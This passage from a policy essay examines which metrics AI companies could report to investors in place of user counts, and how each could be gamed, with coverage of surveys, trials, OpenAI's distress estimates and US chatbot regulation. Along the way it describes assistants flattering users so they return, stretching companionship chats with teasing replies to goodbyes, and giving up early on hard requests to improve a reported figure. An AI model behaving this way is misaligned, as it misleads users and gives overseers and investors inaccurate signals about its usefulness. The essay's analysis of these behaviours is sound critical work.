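How often people used AI was the strongest predictor of how much they valued it. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers found that the median valuation was $36.90 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent ones. This is the best support here for the companies' argument, because people who return regularly also report that they would lose more by stopping.

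However, nobody in the survey had to give anything up, and people may answer differently when the money is real. The price people ask for also rises with dependence, so a smoker might want a lot of money to go a month without cigarettes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates leave out harms such as "digital addiction". They also asked about all AI tools together, so the answers can't show whether people return most to the assistant that helps them most. Users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not differ significantly in how much they valued AI.

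In a later survey, the number of users rose while the average value each placed on generative AI fell slightly. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* put the total value to American users at $183 billion a year in July 2026, up from $172 billion in March, with all of the growth coming from additional users. New users may value AI less than those who started earlier, and the fall in average value could partly be chance. Either way, a company that reported only its user count would have shown the growth but not the fall.

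### When a return visit is a fair sign of help

Return visits, like revenue, are most reliable as a measure of helpfulness when users can soon tell whether an answer worked and can easily go elsewhere if it didn't. Someone who asks how to fix a spreadsheet, for instance, can see whether the totals are right, so flattery does little to bring them back. None of these experiments tested this directly, but Kirk and colleagues found that a warmer manner barely changed how helpful people considered a chatbot, even though it changed how attached they became. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, people who used AI for technical help or to find information also valued it more than otherwise similar users did.

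When people return to an assistant, that is a poor sign that it helped them with a personal conflict, because the person who would correct a bad answer is usually not in the conversation. It is also a poor sign in companionship, where a teasing reply to a goodbye can keep people talking without making them expect to enjoy staying. The same is true in learning, where the useful part is often the effort students would like to avoid. It is probably also true of medical and legal questions when the consequences of a mistake take months to appear.

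A company can't make its return rate a reliable measure of how much its assistant helps people just by excluding a small group of vulnerable users. Lonely or dependent people may return often without getting better, and children have less experience in judging what is good for them. But Cheng and colleagues found that flattery affected people's judgment across differences in personality and familiarity with AI, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that its effects were not concentrated among people with weak social ties. An ordinary user may also return to the same assistant for good reasons when working on a spreadsheet and for bad ones after an argument.

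Most use of general assistants seems to be the kind in which returning is a more reliable sign that the assistant helped. In the March survey, 84% of users sought information from AI and 22% used it for self-expression. A high return rate for ChatGPT or Gemini is therefore reasonable evidence that many people find it useful. A rise of one or two percent between two versions is much weaker evidence, because it could come entirely from the conversations in which people most like to be told they are right.

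## Which reported figures would reward usefulness

A replacement for daily users would have to work when a company compares two similar versions of an assistant, and it should meet four tests:

1. It rises when users get more of what they came for, or get it at less cost, and not otherwise.
2. People outside the company can check it.
3. It is expensive to raise without helping users.
4. Investors can relate it to future revenue.

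The fourth test matters because managers will feel little pressure from a number that investors ignore. In August 2025 OpenAI told users that if ChatGPT helps them, they will "decide to subscribe for the long haul". If that is right, usefulness is worth a lot to investors. When a share *r* of subscribers renews each month, the average subscriber stays for 1 ÷ (1 − *r*) months. At $20 a month, the average subscriber pays a total of $400 if the renewal rate is 95% and about $667 if it is 97%.

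### Code that a maintainer accepts

Programming is the easiest case. Software projects have maintainers, who decide which proposed changes to merge, or add to the code. They leave a dated record of each decision, so a company could report:

acceptance rate = changes merged and still in place after 90 days ÷ changes submitted

The maintainer is often not the person who asked the assistant for help. Maintainers know the code and have to repair whatever breaks, so flattery has little effect on them. The 90 days give faults time to appear. Open-source projects have public records, so anyone can recalculate the rate, but most companies keep their code private, and an assistant may do better or worse on that code. The rate is tied fairly directly to revenue, since customers pay for coding assistants to get changes they can use.

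The acceptance rate would reward writing code that a careful reviewer wants to keep. A company could also raise the rate by having its assistant submit easy changes. Suppose an assistant submits 100 substantial changes and maintainers keep 50 of them. If it then submits 400 spelling corrections and maintainers keep 390, the rate rises from 50% to 88%. The assistant is no better at programming, and volunteers have had to review 400 more changes. A company would therefore need to report large and small changes separately.

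### Completed tasks and their cost

Most other tasks have nobody in the maintainer's position. A company could still describe how they went with three figures:

completion share = tasks completed ÷ tasks attempted

cost per completed task = total minutes or dollars users spent ÷ tasks completed

repeat share = questions that users asked again ÷ all questions

Completion share gives engineers a reason to work on whatever the assistant fails at. But someone has to decide what counts as one task, as with the journeys per daily user that Google's search team wanted to count. They also have to decide whether a user who stopped writing had succeeded or given up, and the simplest way to inflate the figure is to count such users as successes. To judge success, the company can ask the user, have a model read the conversation, or look for a result such as a confirmed booking. An outsider can check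 a booking much more easily than a model's assessment of a conversation.

User time per completed task has to include time spent on failures. If someone spends 30 minutes on ten tasks and completes six, the figure is five minutes. This measure rewards short, complete answers, and it also works for agents. OpenAI has pointed out that ChatGPT's agent can book a doctor's appointment while the user is away from the app. Measured by time in the app, that booking would count as almost no use, but this measure would count it as a completed task that took little of the user's time. An assistant could game the figure by giving up early on difficult requests, which would save many minutes and lose few completed tasks.

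Repeat share rewards a clear first answer and is easy to calculate. But it also falls when the assistant sounds so certain that people given a wrong answer don't ask again, and it rises when a student asks for a second explanation, even though the student may be learning something. The figure is useful to a product team as a warning sign, but investors could easily misread it.

### Asking people later

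A company could also wait a week, until users have had time to try the advice, and then ask:

delayed approval = users who say the answer helped ÷ users the company asked

An assistant's approval rate can depend heavily on whether the company counts users who didn't reply to its survey. If it asks 1,000 users, 100 reply and 80 of them approve, approval is 80% of those who replied but only 8% of those asked. The true figure for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 8% to 98%, so the company should publish the response rate too. It should also survey people who have stopped using the assistant, because they probably include many of the dissatisfied users.

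Delayed approval rewards advice that still looks good after someone has tried it. It works well for recipes and tax forms but less well for quarrels. If the assistant wrongly tells a user they were right, the user may still believe it a week later. A company could inflate the figure by surveying people mostly after simple tasks or by asking whether they enjoyed the conversation. Outside pollsters could run the same survey as a check.

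They could also ask what people would need to be paid to give up the product:

median value = the monthly payment that half of users would accept to go without it

Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much they would need to be paid to give up all AI tools. Asked about a single assistant, the question measures how much better it is than the user's next choice. This matters to investors because a company has trouble raising the price of a product its customers could easily replace. A company can make its assistant hard to replace by improving it or by making it difficult to leave, and the figure rewards both. The median value will be high if the assistant holds two years of users' notes and doesn't let them export those notes. Users' dependence on the assistant also raises the value. Answers are more reliable when researchers actually pay some participants and confirm that they stop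 using the product.

### Comparing people with and without access

A randomized trial measures benefit most directly:

benefit = average outcome with access − average outcome without access

A company could report how its assistant affects an outcome, such as test scores, which the tutoring trials measured, or hours spent on paperwork. Reporting this would reward the company for improving people's results, whether or not they enjoy using the assistant or return to it often.

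A company can't easily keep a comparison group from using an assistant when people can switch to another one. It can instead offer a free subscription to a randomly chosen group, compare that group with everyone else, and divide the difference in average outcomes by the difference in the share of people who use the assistant. Suppose 60% of those who get the offer use the assistant, compared with 20% of the others, and everyone who got the offer spends an average of six minutes less on paperwork each day. The saving per additional user is 6 ÷ 0.4, or 15 minutes a day. This assumes the offer changed outcomes only by getting more people to use the assistant. If people in the other group use a rival product, the trial measures the benefit over that product.

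Trials are slow and expensive. The main way to game them is to run ten and publish the best, so a company would have to register each trial in advance, including its participants and the outcome it will measure. Investors may also find it hard to turn a gain in test scores into a revenue forecast.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

Measures of benefit can miss serious harm to a small group. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) set a precedent for publishing figures about such users:

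| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, if ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap. The last column uses the weekly count that OpenAI announced the same month.

These are estimates of how many users may be in distress, and many of those people would have been in distress without ChatGPT. A harm rate would need to focus on what the assistant did:

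rate of poor responses = replies that broke the company's standards in these conversations ÷ all replies in them

OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 had reduced such replies by 65% to 80%, but did not give the starting rate. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. In deliberately difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, 97% of the updated model's replies met OpenAI's standards, according to automated grading, up from 50% for the previous GPT-5 model. OpenAI warned that error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary use.

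Rare events are also hard to count. Suppose 700 of a million users show real signs of psychosis or mania, and software detects 630 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other users, it adds almost 10,000 false positives, and the apparent rate is about 1.1%. If it wrongly flags only 0.1%, the apparent rate for the same users falls to about 0.16%. OpenAI acknowledged that it has to accept some false positives and cautioned that its later figures might not be comparable to earlier ones. The clinicians who graded the model's replies agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

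A published rate of poor responses would reward careful replies to people in trouble. It would also give a company a reason to use software that is less sensitive at detecting poor responses, or to block distressed users, who might be worse off with nobody to talk to. Investors can relate the rate to revenue mainly through the cost of lawsuits and regulation.

### The two assistants again

Assistant B ranked higher than Assistant A on daily users and time spent, although both solved five tasks a week for each user. Two more assumptions are enough to calculate most of the new figures: each task takes 20 minutes without an assistant, and users value their time at $15 an hour.

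| Per user, in one week | Assistant A | Assistant B | Better assistant by this figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion share | 100% | 100% | Tie |
| Minutes per completed task | 2 | 11.2 | A |
| Share of visits that repeat a question | 0% | 29% | A |
| Minutes saved compared with no access | 90 | 44 | A |
| Payment needed to give it up | $22.50 | $11 | A |

The repeat share for B is its two extra visits divided by seven. The minutes saved are the 100 minutes five tasks would take without help, minus the 10 or 56 minutes they take with it. The payment in the last row is 25 cents for each minute saved.

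Completion share does not reverse the ranking, because B eventually solves every task. A trial that counted only solved tasks would also fail to show the difference, since even people without an assistant solve all five. Delayed approval, like thumbs-up ratings, could favor either assistant. The rate of poor responses doesn't help either, since nobody in the example is in distress.

The payment users would need to give up an assistant depends on what else is available. If B's users could switch to A at no cost, they would give up B without being paid. A's users would still need $11.50 a week to accept B instead.

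### Steering people to easy tasks

None of the candidates passes all four tests:

| Figure | Follows benefit | Outsiders can check it | Costly to game | Related to revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code acceptance rate | Mostly | Yes, in public projects | Partly | Yes |
| Completion share | Partly | With an audit | No | Partly |
| Cost per completed task | Mostly | With an audit | Partly | Yes, if customers pay for results |
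| Repeat share | Partly | With an audit | No | Weakly |
| Delayed approval | Mostly, but less for personal advice | Yes, by survey | Partly | Partly |
| Benefit of access | Yes | Yes, if registered in advance | Yes | Weakly |
| Payment to give it up | Mostly | Yes, by survey | Partly | Yes |
| Rate of poor responses | Only for harm | With an audit | No | Through legal costs |

Completion share is the most natural headline figure and one of the easiest to inflate. Suppose users bring an assistant 500 easy tasks and 500 hard ones, and it completes 95% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones. Each completed easy task saves four minutes, and each completed hard task saves an hour. The company can raise its completion share by turning away 400 of the hard tasks with advice to see a professional. It can also raise it by showing buttons that suggest amusing things to try, which prompt 1,000 more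 easy tasks that nobody needed and that save no time.

| | Before | Turns away hard tasks | Adds trivial tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 1,000 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Tasks completed | 675 | 515 | 1,625 |
| Completion share | 67.5% | 85.8% | 81.3% |
| Hours saved | 232 | 72 | 232 |

Both methods raise completion share without improving the assistant. Publishing the number of completed tasks as well would reveal the first method, which lowers that number from 675 to 515, but not the second, which raises both figures. Hours saved is a better figure to publish alongside completion share because it drops by more than two-thirds under the first method and stays the same under the second.

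A pair of reported figures works only if the low-effort ways of improving one worsen the other or leave it unchanged. Completion share and minutes per completed task would be a bad pair, because doing more easy tasks would improve both. A practical arrangement would be to publish completion share every quarter and estimate hours saved once a year in a randomized trial.

A company could also calculate completion with a fixed mix of tasks, much as statisticians track prices with a fixed basket of goods. In the example, weighting easy and hard tasks equally keeps the result at 67.5% in all three columns. The company could still cheat by turning away only the hardest tasks or by relabeling easy ones as hard, so someone outside the company would have to check the labels.

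### Who could require these figures

The SEC can make listed companies explain the metrics they publish, but its 2020 guidance doesn't prescribe any. The agency could propose a rule on reporting usefulness, or its staff could ask a company why it discusses completed tasks on earnings calls but not in its filings. SEC disclosure rules apply to Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, and will apply to OpenAI once it lists its shares.

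The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, has already demanded much more detail. In September 2025 it sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, according to Tech Policy Press' *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*. The orders belong to a study and don't accuse the companies of breaking the law. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave each company 45 days to provide, among other things:

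- monthly counts of daily and monthly active users, by age group
- the median, 75th and 95th percentile of minutes per session and per day
- plans to make chats longer or more frequent, including presentations to investors
- features designed to lengthen chats, or likely to do so
- research on what affects engagement, including A/B tests
- monthly numbers of complaints

Together, the answers could document all four steps linking a figure reported to investors with an assistant's behavior. The percentiles would also show how long the heaviest users stay. But the FTC did not ask how often users got what they came for, so the study will reveal more about engagement and harm than about usefulness.

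Investors will not see most of the answers, because the FTC publishes confidential business information only in aggregate or without names. The agency has published a report from such a study before, on partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies (FTC, 2025), but it had apparently not published one on companion chatbots by early December 2026. In October it also subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* describes the subpoenas as part of a separate consumer protection investigation that began in the summer.

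States have moved faster. Twelve had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). California has gone furthest on reporting. Its law, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), requires operators to report each year, from July 1, 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. They must also describe their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. The state will post the data online.

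The number of referrals will be hard to interpret because it could rise when more users are in crisis, when the chatbot detects more of them or when the company grows. Dividing by the number of users would help, but the law limits the report to listed items, which don't include user numbers. An earlier draft of the law, described in an analysis for the California Legislature, would have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself. The second count would have come much closer to measuring the assistant's behavior.

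California's second law, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, requires risk assessments and independent audits of child safety. It is the only US law to require both for companion chatbots, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*. Most of its duties begin in July 2027, and it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots, as Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*. The lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury. The state's attorney general can obtain an audit report only for cause and must keep it confidential, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026). The April version of the bill would have required the attorney general to publish an annual report on the audits, as California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) shows, but the digest of the final law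 mentions no such report.

Other states mostly restrict features without requiring companies to publish figures. New York's 2025 companion law has no reporting requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. In October 2026 the state banned a dozen kinds of "unsafe" companion features for users under 18, starting on January 1 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. It lists a Michigan bill that has passed one chamber as covering engagement optimization but not audits or transparency reports. A ban can stop a harmful practice sooner than a published figure can, but it doesn't let investors compare how well assistants work.

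Auditors could check the share of tasks a company says its assistant completes by regrading a random sample. If they regrade 1,000 tasks and find that the assistant completed 80% of them, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to refute a claim of 90%. The auditors under Adam's Law will check compliance with child safety rules, so another law or a contract would have to give them this job.

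A large investor could write such a contract, because the lead investor in a private funding round can ask for completion figures and an outside check before signing. Other investors and the public might never see the results, though. The arrangement is harder after a company lists its shares, because US rules restrict sharing important information with selected investors.

### Privacy, comparison, lawsuits and investors

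Judging whether an assistant completed a task can mean reading private conversations, including medical and legal ones. Companies already do some of this. OpenAI, for example, classified messages to estimate how many users were in distress. Publishing one percentage for millions of people reveals little about any of them, but giving auditors the conversations behind it is riskier. Companies could reduce that risk by asking sampled users for permission, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse. Surveys and trials with volunteers avoid this privacy risk because participants choose what to share.

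Figures from different companies may also not be comparable. An assistant that mostly fixes spreadsheets should complete more of its tasks than one used for legal disputes. Comparing a company's figures with its own earlier ones is safer, provided its definitions stay the same. A shared set of test tasks would allow comparisons between companies, but developers would soon train their assistants to do well on it. Investors still find usage counts useful, although those are hard to compare too.

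Lawsuits are a more serious obstacle. A company that publishes a rate of poor responses gives plaintiffs evidence that it knew about a problem, so a cautious company might decide not to measure harm at all. California's 2025 law lets injured people sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Oregon and Washington also let individuals sue, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Levy reported that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults.

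California's confidential audits reduce this fear but keep the results from investors. A legislature could instead require every large company to publish the same rate and specify that the rate alone doesn't prove a violation. People could still sue over what happened to them. Even if a company publishes nothing, its internal records can come out in court, as Google's emails and Meta's time goals did.

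Investors may not care about these figures as long as revenue grows. Anthropic, whose customers pay for the work directly, did think falling costs per task were worth including in its prospectus. A company that sells subscriptions could show investors whether users whose tasks succeed renew more often. If they don't, investors would be right to give task success little weight.

Advertising is harder to reconcile with these figures. If users spent less time per completed task, there would be less time to show them ads, so revenue could fall for several quarters. Companies that rely on advertising therefore have the least reason to publish such a figure voluntarily, and a legal requirement would make the most difference for them.
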